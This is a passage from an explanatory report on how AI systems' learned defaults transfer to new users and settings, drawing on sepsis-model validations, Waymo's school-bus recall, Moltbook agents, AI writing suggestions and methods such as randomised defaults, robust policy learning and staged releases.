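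Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, discuss why Epic's sepsis model performed worse in several of these studies, including one from 2021, than in Epic's own tests. One possible reason is that patterns learned at some hospitals did not hold at others. But the model also used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics probably already suspects an infection. The definition of sepsis was also not based on clinical criteria. These two problems would have distorted Epic's results even if every hospital had been identical.

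The definition of sepsis alone can change a model's score considerably. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. The model scored 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions the researchers used. Under the definition that gave 0.89, the score fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, often a sign that the doctor suspects sepsis. The hospitals, patients and model were the same each time, so a gap of this size between two studies doesn't show that a model transferred badly.

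In 2022, Epic released the second version of the model, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Epic reported scores of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems, where it scored 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
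| Accuracy score | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Wong and colleagues suggest several local reasons for these differences. The model seems better at spotting infections patients arrive with than those they catch in hospital, and more cases at Emory and MetroHealth began in the emergency department. Dutta and colleagues found a similar pattern within one health system, where the model scored 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The Michigan and Oregon sites are specialist centres, whose patients tended to stay longer and had sepsis more often.

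The model also can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and hospitals differ in how quickly they run one. In Michigan, 30% of patients who developed sepsis had no reliable prediction before it began.

The table also shows why a hospital should not copy another's alert threshold. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would catch fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases. Emory would get more false alarms if it used Michigan's threshold of 14.

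Even if a model distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it equally well at every hospital, a larger share of its alerts would be false where sepsis is rarer. At Michigan's threshold, the model catches 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags about 17% of other patients. About 4.1% of the patients in the analysis had sepsis, so 13% of those flagged had it. At MetroHealth, where 1.8% of patients had sepsis, the same error rates would mean that only 6% of those flagged had it.

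These studies are weak evidence about transfer, because every hospital had adjusted the second version to its own patients before the test. The patients were new, but the hospitals had already supplied training data. Wong and colleagues note that they can't say how the unadjusted model would have performed. The second version also has a new design, so its better results could come from that design, the local adjustment or both. A hospital could separate these causes by running the adjusted and unadjusted versions on the same patients.

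Agents could probably do more harm than this comparison suggests. Clinicians would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts from the second version to catch one patient who will develop sepsis within twelve hours. They can dismiss the false alerts, though doing so takes time and attention. An agent that ordered treatment after every alert would treat many patients who didn't need it.

### Waymo's cars and school buses

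Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. On 22 September 2025, one stopped for a school bus in Atlanta, then drove around it and passed close to children getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an inquiry in October. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) notes that Waymo's system was driving about two million miles a week, and that other such incidents had probably happened already.

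Waymo explained the cause that December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has a feature that keeps cars from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. An update released on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The feature then overrode the rule to stay stopped, and the car drove on to clear the path while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

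The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed software on all of them that prioritises staying stopped. The filing links 12 traffic citations to the fault, the last on 14 November, and reports no collisions.

Waymo's driverless cars continued to pass school buses illegally in Austin, Texas. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo on 24 November, refers to a letter in which the city's school district listed 19 incidents. The district said that five of them happened after Waymo reported on 5 November that updates were in place, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Some of those cars may not have received the update yet.

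Later cases are harder to explain that way. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test with two of its cars, but recorded two or three more violations afterwards. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that on 19 December a Waymo car drove through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross the road to a waiting bus. The district had issued 25 tickets by early March, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* describes another case on 25 March.

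*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a different problem in a case from 12 January. An empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus, then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

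The School Bus Fleet headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates this finding, because the NTSB's report is preliminary and the board has not yet determined a probable cause. But the November update changed how the car weighs two driving rules, so it could not prevent a wrong answer from a person.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's count rose by only about six between late November and early March. If NHTSA's figures include the 19 earlier cases from Austin, many of the later incidents must have happened in other cities or without a ticket. Waymo says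 it has received no citations since March, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

None of these records shows that behaviour learned in other cities caused the failures. Waymo's filing describes a conflict between a feature that engineers designed and a later software update, which could have appeared in any city. That conflict may not explain every case, because Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, and any before 20 August must have had another cause.

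The number of violations in each city doesn't show whether the cars did worse in new cities. By January 2026, Austin had documented 23 school-bus violations and Atlanta nine, while the Los Angeles school district had documented none. But Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses, which helped it find violations, and state laws differ on whether drivers must stop for a bus on a four-lane road. Researchers would need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus in each city.

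One default can reach every city at once. Waymo sent the August update to its whole driverless fleet, so a single conflict between two rules affected thousands of cars. The November update reached them all within twelve days, which is an advantage of central control. By contrast, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used Epic's first sepsis model in 2025, three years after Epic released the second.

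The case also shows how hard it can be for people outside the company to correct a local fault. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off hours, and Waymo refused. The city could not order it to stop, because Texas has barred cities from regulating self-driving cars since 2017. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told the Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but that "the Waymos were not learning". Waymo's cars share software, so a ticket doesn't change how they drive until engineers find the cause of the fault and alter that software.

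Waymo says its cars handle school buses better than human drivers do. People commit far more violations in total, with cameras in Austin now recording a little over 7,000 a year, but there are also far more human drivers, so these totals can't show which is safer per encounter. Even if Waymo is right about the average, the district had no way to correct a repeated fault on its own streets.

### Failures that look like normal service

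Users notice some failures at once. A player who keeps bumping into an agent in Overcooked knows that something is wrong and can step aside. Clinicians who answer one false alarm after another can complain. Developers can count the complaints, corrections and abandoned sessions that result from these failures.

Other failures look like normal service. Austin's bus drivers had not told the district about the Waymo cars, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district discovered the violations only when the Atlanta incident prompted it to review its camera footage. A passenger might have noticed only a short stop. The lack of documented cases in Los Angeles could mean that the cars behaved well there, or that nobody had checked.

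A hospital patient with sepsis who triggers no alert can look like a patient at low risk, and even a careful validation can miss them. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly from orders for laboratory cultures and antibiotics, so their study did not count as sepsis cases any patients who never received these. If the model and the doctors both missed a case, the patient would be recorded as healthy and the model's prediction as correct.

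The wrong patient count and the shop owner's tidy website described earlier were both failures of this kind. Such errors can only be found with a record that does not depend on the user noticing them, such as bus-camera footage, the hospital's database or a list of the files that existed before the agent began.

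## Does the agent adapt to new users, or do users adapt to the agent?

A poor match between an agent and a new user can improve because the agent changes or because the user does. Either way, the user makes fewer corrections, so the developer's records may look the same. The evidence that agents take on their owners' habits is large-scale but indirect. The evidence that people take on an AI system's habits comes from smaller, controlled experiments.

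### Agents that resemble their owners

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Its agents run on OpenClaw, a program that lets people keep an agent on their own computer and use it for everyday work such as drafting messages. Owners can also send the agent to Moltbook, where it decides for itself what to post. Each agent's profile can link to its owner's Twitter account. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used these links to match 10,659 agents with their owners. It compared 44,588 Moltbook posts from about the site's first week with up to ten recent tweets from each owner.

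Luo and colleagues measured 43 features of the writing, covering topics, moral and political values, emotional tone and style. For each feature, they ranked the owners and the agents and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. Owners and agents agreed more than chance would explain on 37 of the 43 features. The agreement was weak, with a median of 0.067. The highest figure was 0.174, for the use of capital letters. Ten tweets give only a rough picture of a person, which lowers these figures. They also cite earlier work in which the same person's style on two platforms correlated at only about 0.10 to 0.15.

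The rankings show only how agents compare with each other. On a scale of emotional tone from −1 to 1, agents averaged 0.45 and owners 0.13. A gloomy owner's agent was likely to be a little less cheerful than other agents, but could still be much more cheerful than its owner. The researchers link this difference to the positive tone common in language models, so a learned default probably remained alongside what the agents picked up from their owners.

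The study considers four explanations for the agents' resemblance to their owners. Owners may have described a personality that appears in the agent's public profile, or they may have written one into private set-up files. Moltbook may have fed owners' tweets to their agents. Finally, the agents may have picked up their owners' habits from conversations and files during ordinary use.

Public profiles can't be the whole explanation, because about half of the agents had none and 33 of the 37 features still matched among those agents. Moltbook's privacy policy also doesn't mention any permission to read tweets. The private files are harder to rule out, because the researchers could not see them. They argue that an owner would usually specify one or two things, such as a topic, whereas pairs that matched in one area also tended to match in others. But this tendency was also weak, and they accept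 that an owner could describe everything in one file. They conclude that learning from interaction fits the evidence best, but they don't claim to have proved it.

Some of the "agents" may also have been people posting by hand. When the researchers removed the fifth of agents whose timing looked most human, 32 of the 37 features still matched. Some owners may have been reacting to their agents. The researchers rule this out in the paper's introduction, saying that the tweets came first, but they collected each owner's latest tweets several days after the posts.

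If agents learn from their owners, the resemblance should grow with use, and a study that followed agents from their first day could check this. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month and found that after a post received many upvotes, an agent's later posts moved away from its stated persona, and moved further as it interacted more. This suggests that agents also adapt to their audience, although a stated persona is not the same as an owner's habits.

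Adapting to an owner can also compromise the owner's privacy. Luo and colleagues used a language model to search for private details and found that 35% of the agents had revealed something about their owner, most often the owner's work. Agents that resembled their owners more closely were slightly more likely to do so.

### Writers who move towards the suggestion

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested whether people change their writing to match an AI system's. The study randomly assigned 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write with or without AI suggestions. Everyone wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. GPT-4o offered those with suggestions up to ten words at a time as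 they typed, which they could accept with one key.

The suggestions often suited a Western writer. The first food suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Yet Indian participants accepted 25% of suggestions in an average task, compared with 19% for American participants.

Both groups wrote faster with suggestions. Indians' average time per text fell by 35%, from 278 to 180 seconds, and Americans' fell by 30%, from 232 to 161 seconds. The difference between these reductions could be due to chance. The paper's claim that Americans benefited more is based on their higher score on another measure, a participant's writing speed divided by the number of suggestions they accepted. But the speed includes words that participants typed themselves, so if two people write equally fast, the one who accepts more suggestions scores lower.

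The paper also reports that Indians changed at least one suggestion in 63.5% of tasks and Americans in 59.4%. It calls this difference significant, but the test counted repeated resamples of the same 260 tasks as new data. A four-point gap between groups of this size could easily be chance. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think the suggestions saved Indians less time than Americans.

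The evidence for a change in style is better. Agarwal and colleagues trained a program to tell Indian from American authors. It was right 91% of the time for texts written without suggestions and 84% for texts written with them. For the emails alone, which mention no food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%. Suggestions also moved Indian writing towards unaided American writing more than they moved American writing towards unaided Indian writing, although both effects were small. Correcting grammar doesn't explain the change, because suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

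The texts written with suggestions lost specific detail. For example, one participant writing about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with their family. Another, writing with suggestions, described family gatherings and a time "filled with happiness and warmth", which would suit almost any holiday.

A model trained for Indian users did little better. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with Sarvam-M, an Indian model, in a similar experiment with 115 Indians. On a scale where 1 means identical, texts written with Sarvam-M scored 0.575 for similarity to texts Indians wrote unaided, and those written with GPT-4o scored 0.559. When the researchers told Sarvam-M that the user was Indian, its first suggestions were all Indian foods, festivals and people, but it still described them in generic phrases. The unaided and GPT-4o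 groups are the same size as the Indian groups in the earlier experiment and may be the same people, so the study is better read as an extension of that experiment than as an independent replication.

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) repeated the set-up with 149 new participants. Indian participants again relied on the AI more than American participants did, with accepted suggestions making up 44% of their text on average, compared with 18% for Americans.

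A later experiment suggests that the effect doesn't depend on the AI being Western. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Japanese and 89 American workers to write three emails to a supervisor in their own language. They wrote the first alone and received an AI-generated draft for each of the other two. One draft was direct, and the other was deferential, full of apologies and polite requests. The researchers counted markers of indirectness and deference per 100 words, and compared each email written with a draft to the one the person had written alone.

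| Writers | Change with the direct draft | Change with the deferential draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.7 | +0.2 |
| American | −0.5 | +4.9 |

Each group's writing style changed most when the draft's style was foreign to it. This is partly because, on average, 87–95% of the words in the final emails came from the draft. Every email therefore ended up close to the draft's style, so the people whose own style differed most from the draft's changed most. The high share of draft words also shows that participants did little to restore their own style.

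The experiment probably overstates what happens in an ordinary office. Sakai and colleagues chose the drafts for their contrast, nobody sent the emails, and the analysis left out people who had declined a draft, including about a third of the Americans. The experiment also can't show whether people write differently when they later work alone.

### Why people keep a default

Research on defaults is much older than AI agents. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. Most of the studies found that people pick an option more often when someone has preselected it for them. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.83. Columbia Business School, where three of the four researchers worked, says that people given two options choose the preselected one about 27 percent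 more often on average.

The effect varied widely between studies, so the average is a poor predictor of the effect for any one agent. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) similarly points out that recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects than the famous early experiments. A combined average can also be too high if studies that found no effect were less likely to be published.

One of those early experiments, on organ donation, shows how a default can hide what people want. When participants had to choose without a default, 79% agreed to donate. That figure was 82% when the default was to donate, and 42% when the default was not to donate. In that last group, 58% kept the default, although the first group's answers suggest that only about 21% would have chosen not to donate if there had been no default.

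People keep defaults partly because changing them takes effort, and partly because a default can look like a recommendation. Both reasons apply to an agent, whose user may assume that it behaves as it does because that works best. In most studies of defaults, however, people can see the options. An agent's user may not know that it could behave differently, which could make its defaults harder to change than a ticked box on a form.

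Users may also fail to notice the influence. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) combined an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions with interviews in which 19 people watched replays of their own sessions. The AI's suggestions were designed to take one side on whether social media is good for society. Writers often read a suggestion before they had finished forming their own idea, then built on it. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text. Topics in the suggestions were more likely to appear in the finished essays, even after Bhat and colleagues accounted for the words that writers had accepted directly. A record of accepted suggestions would therefore miss part of the influence.

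### How a kept default becomes approval

Suppose an agent gives long answers by default, and 100 new users arrive. Thirty like long answers. The other 70 would prefer short ones, but only 28 of them (40%) change the setting, and the remaining 42 put up with long answers. The log then shows 72 users keeping the default, although only 30 of them prefer it.

A developer who treats each user's setting as that user's preference will conclude that 72% of users prefer long answers, when only 30% do. The error carries over into preference training. Under the Bradley–Terry model described earlier, a split of 72 to 28 puts long answers ln(72/28) = 0.94 points ahead, when the users' real preferences would put long answers 0.85 points behind.

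More generally, if a share q of users like the default and a share c of the others change it, the share who keep it is

1 − c(1 − q).

If 40% of the users who dislike the default change it (c = 0.4), at least 60% of all users keep it, even if nobody likes it. The developer cannot tell from the log alone how many users like the default. If 72% keep it, that fits the example, but it also fits a population in which 72% like the default and everyone else changes it, or one in which nobody likes it and 28% change it.

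The next round of retraining can increase the error. Suppose the retrained agent mentions short answers less often, so that only 30% of dissatisfied users change the setting. Of the next 100 users, 21 change it and 79 keep it. Approval seems to have risen from 72% to 79%, although the new users want the same things as the first ones. A company that retrains on users' reactions every few hours, as Cursor did, could repeat this many times before anyone complained. The developer has plenty of evidence here, unlike the agent in the lock-in described earlier, which never gathered any about the alternative. But the evidence is biased, and data from more users would make the approval figure more precise without correcting it.

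Some of the 42 may also get used to long answers. If ten come to prefer them, real approval rises to 40%, and the developer's mistaken belief becomes partly true. This hardly matters for answer length, but it matters more if people lose their own way of writing to a superior or describing a religious festival.

Agarwal and colleagues describe a slower version of the same loop, in which people publish text shaped by Western suggestions and developers train later models on it. Indians in their experiment accepted more suggestions, so using acceptance to measure satisfaction would have made them look like the more satisfied group.

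### Finding out what users would choose

The simplest remedy is to ask users what they prefer. If all 100 users answered truthfully, the developer would learn that 30 like long answers. A developer with thousands of users might ask a random 100 to avoid interrupting everyone, which gives a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The result also depends on who replies. If dissatisfied users are twice as likely to answer, only 18% of replies will favour the default.

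Users may find it hard to describe the style they want. Agarwal and colleagues suggest asking them for writing samples that the agent could follow. The samples would need to date from before the person started using AI, or they might already reflect the AI's default style. Sakai and colleagues suggest either asking about style when a person signs up or inferring it from their location or earlier edits. They warn that inference can stereotype people and that questions add work.

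A developer can also start a few users, chosen at random, with the alternative. Suppose 1,000 new users arrive with the same preferences as before, and 100 of them start with short answers:

| Starting option | Users | Kept it | Changed it | Share who kept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 900 | 648 | 252 | 72% |
| Short answers | 100 | 88 | 12 | 88% |

More people keep short answers, so short answers are the better default. The developer can also estimate how many people prefer each option, assuming that everyone prefers one of the two and that dissatisfied users are equally likely to change either default. The shares who changed the default, 28% and 12%, then add up to the share of dissatisfied users who make a change, 40%. Dividing the 12% who switched to long answers by this 40% gives the share who prefer long answers, 30%.

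The trial harms users who get the wrong option. Of the 100 users who started with short answers, 30 wanted long ones, and 18 of those 30 never switched. In this example, it still helped more people than it harmed, but the developer could not have known that beforehand. Such trials are also unsuitable for actions that the agent cannot undo.

The third remedy is to divide the count of logged choices for each option by how often the agent offered it. The log above contains 648 users who kept long answers and 88 who kept short ones. Training on these raw counts would strengthen the old default, mainly because more users started with it. Dividing each count by the share of users who started with that option gives 648 / 0.9 = 720 for long answers and 88 / 0.1 = 880 for short ones, so short answers correctly rank higher.

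Weighting requires nothing extra from users, but the developer must have recorded the chance of each user seeing each option. It also magnifies chance variation. Each user who kept short answers counts as ten, so if ten fewer had kept them, the weighted total would fall by 100. Weighting works only if the agent varied what it offered, because an option that nobody saw has no data to weight. It also corrects only for how often people saw an option, so the figure of 720 in 1,000 still includes everyone who disliked long answers and did nothing about it.

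None of these methods fully captures influence that users don't notice, such as the effect of the suggested topics in Bhat and colleagues' study. A developer could measure that influence by withholding suggestions from a small random group and comparing what they write with what other users write. The group would lose the time that suggestions save, which was more than a minute and a half per text for the Indian participants in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment.

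## How can a developer test learned defaults before and after new users arrive?

Before any new users arrive, a developer can compare the people in its records with what it knows about the people it will serve. It can then try the agent with real members of the target population, compare the learned default with a cold start, and release the agent to a small share of users first. The later checks take more effort and put real users at some risk, but they catch problems that the early ones miss.

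### Comparing recorded traits

Suppose a coding assistant's records cover nine experienced programmers for every beginner. It completed 70% of the experienced programmers' tasks and 40% of the beginners', for an average of 67%. If the new market has seven beginners for every three experienced programmers and both rates stay the same, the average would fall to 49%. The developer can work this out before launch if it recorded each user's experience and the result of each task.

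The forecast assumes that beginners in the new market want the same things, and work in the same conditions, as beginners in the old one. Comparing traits can't reveal *concept drift*, Blanchet and colleagues' term for similar users wanting different things. It also misses anything nobody recorded, such as whether users keep backups. If the traits match poorly, the developer has good reason to collect more data before launch, and the other checks are still worth doing even if they match closely.

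### Choosing a default for the worst case

If the developer can't tell how the new users will differ, it can choose a default that holds up across many possible populations. This is the idea behind *distributionally robust policy learning*, the method that Blanchet and colleagues compare to buying insurance. A policy π is a rule that picks an action for each user from what the agent knows about them, X. The developer chooses the π that achieves

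max over π of [ min over all P with D(P‖P₀) ≤ δ of E_P[Y(π(X))] ].

Here P₀ is the source population, P is a possible target population, and E_P[Y(π(X))] is the policy's average result in P. D(P‖P₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far P is from P₀ and is zero when they are identical. The developer sets δ, the largest divergence to guard against.

Suppose the assistant can either act without asking or ask first. Acting is worth 1 to every experienced programmer and 0 to every beginner, while asking is worth 0.85 and 0.75. Beginners make up 10% of the source population. If their share rises to q, the distance is q·ln(q/0.1) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/0.9), so each δ sets a limit on q:

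| Distance allowed (δ) | Largest share of beginners | Worst case, acting | Worst case, asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 0.044 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 0.154 | 30% | 0.70 | 0.82 |

Asking first is the better choice once δ exceeds about 0.02. It lowers the average from 0.90 to 0.84 if the new users are just like the old ones, but raises it from 0.70 to 0.82 if 30% of the new users are beginners.

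Blanchet and colleagues suggest two ways to choose δ. A developer that has already served several places can measure how much those populations differed, which works if the next place differs in similar ways. Otherwise, it can decide how large a drop in performance it will accept and use the largest δ that keeps the worst case within that limit. Here, a developer that will accept a worst case 0.08 below the original 0.90 could use a δ of 0.154.

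The developer doesn't have to search through every possible population. The worst-case average for a given policy equals

max over α ≥ 0 of [ −α·ln E_P₀[exp(−Y/α)] − α·δ ],

which needs only data from the source population. In effect, the formula gives more weight to users with poor results. For acting without asking at δ = 0.154, each beginner counts about 3.9 times as much as each experienced programmer, which raises the beginners' share from 10% to 30%.

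Like the weighting of logged choices described earlier, the method works only if the agent had some chance of trying every action. It also can't represent a kind of user who was absent from the source population, however large δ is. It allows for some concept drift, but only towards results that were possible in the source population.

The method also favours actions whose results vary less by chance. In one of Blanchet and colleagues' simulations, the results of three actions had standard deviations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The robust policy chose the least variable action more often than an ordinary policy did, and the most variable one less often. That suits an agent that might delete files, but it could deny users a style of answer that works very well for some and badly for others.

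### Testing with real members of the target population

Simulated users are a cheap way to find obvious faults, but they are easier to serve than people. Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulated users with 451 real participants. The simulated users were more cooperative and gave complete information at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to try something else quietly, while people pushed back. They also rated the agent too highly. GPT-5.1, for example, overrated its overall quality by 18% of the rating scale and its human-likeness by 55%.

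The similarity score, out of 100, combines behaviour, task results and ratings. The best simulated user scored 76.0, while separate groups of real people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Models with greater general ability were not reliably more realistic, so a developer can't count on a stronger model to close this gap.

Even the choice of simulator can change the result. Seshadri and colleagues kept the same shop agent and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

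A simulator can also look accurate because the developer checked it against only one group of users. Seshadri and colleagues chose their 18 tasks so that the agent's success with simulated users averaged 50%. That was almost exactly its average with real speakers of Standard American English. A developer who checked the simulator only against those speakers would have trusted it and overestimated the agent's success with speakers of African American Vernacular English by more than ten percentage points.

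The close match also hid errors that cancelled out. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants on tasks it had never completed with simulated users, but with only 39.0% on tasks it had completed 60% of the time in simulation. Chance probably explains part of this, because the researchers sorted the tasks using just five simulated runs each, and an agent that fails a task five times could well succeed on the sixth.

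### How many people a test needs

To compare two groups' success rates, p₁ and p₂, a developer needs roughly this many independent tasks from each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no gap, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a gap that exists (its *power*). The two dialect groups in Seshadri and colleagues' study had rates of 50.6% and 39.4%, and a gap of that size requires 306 tasks per group. Smaller gaps require far more tasks, such as about 1,560 per group to detect the difference between 50% and 45%.

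Tasks from the same person are not independent, because someone who words one request unclearly will probably do so again. If each person does m tasks and ρ is the correlation between one person's results, the developer should multiply the number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With four tasks each, the requirements are:

| Correlation (ρ) | Tasks per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 306 | 77 |
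| 0.1 | 398 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 582 | 146 |

Seshadri and colleagues had roughly 100 speakers of African American Vernacular English, about enough for the overall comparison if the correlation between tasks from the same speaker (ρ) was 0.1 or less. The comparison between the oldest speakers is smaller, with 88 tasks from 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English and 160 tasks from speakers of Standard American English. Even if every task is independent, this comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 18 points and would usually miss a gap of ten.

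Small groups rarely appear often enough in ordinary use for testing. If a group makes up 3% of users, the developer would need about 10,200 randomly chosen tasks to collect 306 from that group. Recruiting its members directly is much cheaper. Adding people from the larger group helps only a little, because even with unlimited data from them, the developer would still need about 150 tasks from the smaller group. Waymo gives the example of a class of 20 students, 10 of whom fail a test that 30% of students fail elsewhere. The class's higher failure rate could be due to chance, and comparing it with 100,000 students instead of 1,000 barely changes the uncertainty.

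If the developer can't recruit enough people, it should report the range of plausible results instead of concluding that the groups are equal. With 20 successes in 50 independent tasks, the true rate could be from about 26% to 54%. Serious harms need even more caution, because an agent that completes 100 tasks without wrongly deleting a file could still wrongly delete one in up to 3% of tasks. With so few people, the developer may learn more from reading each failure than from a significance test.

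### Comparing the warm start with a cold start

A developer can test whether a learned default helps new users by randomly assigning them to start with the default or from a cold start, then comparing the two groups' success rates. A drop in performance between old and new users doesn't show that the default is at fault, because the new users may bring harder tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time with old users and 55% with new ones. The default helps the new users if a cold start would give them 45%, but harms them if it would give them 62%. Puech and colleagues' evidence gate, described earlier, automates a similar comparison.

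A test's result can depend on who scores it. *AgensFlow* (Koenigstein, 2026) describes a system that learns how to coordinate several language-model agents, including which model to use for each step and which steps to skip. The system first learned on 60 tasks about faults in distributed computer systems. Koenigstein then ran it for eight rounds on 60 tasks about security advisories, both with what it had learned and from scratch.

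A single language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the work from 0 to 1 and preferred the warm start in all eight rounds. Koenigstein then had a panel of three models from different companies, including Haiku, score the work again:

| Warm start's lead over cold start | One judge | Three judges |
|---|---|---|
| All eight rounds | 0.055 | 0.003 |
| Last three rounds | 0.052 | 0.012 |

On the panel's scores, the warm start was 0.041 behind in each of the first two rounds, when it should help most. Its lead over the last three rounds came almost entirely from the final one, so it could easily be chance. Haiku's scores were also the reward the system learned from, and the warm start may have had longer to learn what Haiku scored highly.

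With a warm start, Koenigstein's system used about 21% fewer tokens over the whole run, but there is little evidence that its work improved. The token saving is better established because it doesn't depend on a judge's taste. The experiment carried behaviour between kinds of task, not between groups of users. When the users are new, the developer has a further reason to choose judges carefully, because judges who share the original users' preferences will tend to approve of the defaults learned from them.

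### Releasing to a few users first

A staged release gives the agent to a small share of new users before the rest. The developer should choose these users at random, because people who volunteer for early access may be more experienced than those who come later. If 100,000 people are due to arrive and the developer starts with 5%, a group that makes up 3% of new users will supply about 150 people. If each person does four tasks, split evenly between a warm and a cold start, each start gets about 300 tasks. That is just about enough to detect an 11-point difference between the two starts if the tasks are independent, and too few if they are not.

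The developer should decide in advance what result would stop the release, such as a group doing ten points worse than with a cold start. Monitoring many groups produces false alarms. If 20 separate groups each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. The developer can check an ordinary alarm on a fresh set of users from the same group, but a serious error such as a wrongly deleted folder justifies an immediate pause.

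The developer has to keep monitoring after a good first week, because an early lead can disappear, as it did for the frozen defaults in Lebedeva and colleagues' simulations. The developer should also repeat the checks after each update.

The first users in a staged release are sometimes the company's own staff. In July 2026, Waymo began driverless rides in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver for employees only (Quartz, 2026). This makes some sense for a taxi, because employees ride on the same streets as everyone else. It would work much less well for the coding assistant in the opening example, because the company's programmers resemble the source population and might never notice the fault that made the shop owner lose the invoices.

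### How Waymo enters a new city

Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), which announced five new cities, describes the company's general approach to expansion. Waymo compares the car's driving in the new city with a "proven baseline" and looks for local differences. It adjusts the software where necessary, then tests the changes on real roads and in simulation before releasing them. Waymo says each new city requires fewer adjustments than the last. The announcement gives no pass mark, although the company says elsewhere that it conducts a formal safety review before deployment and has published the criteria.

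Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that replaying recorded traffic is a poor test because the other cars don't react to what the Waymo car does. The company therefore uses simulations in which they do. A separate AI system, the Critic, looks for bad driving both in simulation and on the road, so that the driving software isn't "grading its own homework". Waymo still considers driverless miles irreplaceable, because human supervisors and simulations can mask unusual situations. This agrees with what Zhou and colleagues found about simulated customers. But Waymo built both the Critic and the driving software, so outsiders need independent evidence.

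Researchers have more public data on Waymo's driverless cars than on most AI systems. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage by city and the federal report number of each crash, so researchers can repeat its calculations. It compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas instead of with its own record in older cities. Through March 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with a reported injury than those drivers would have had over the same distance.

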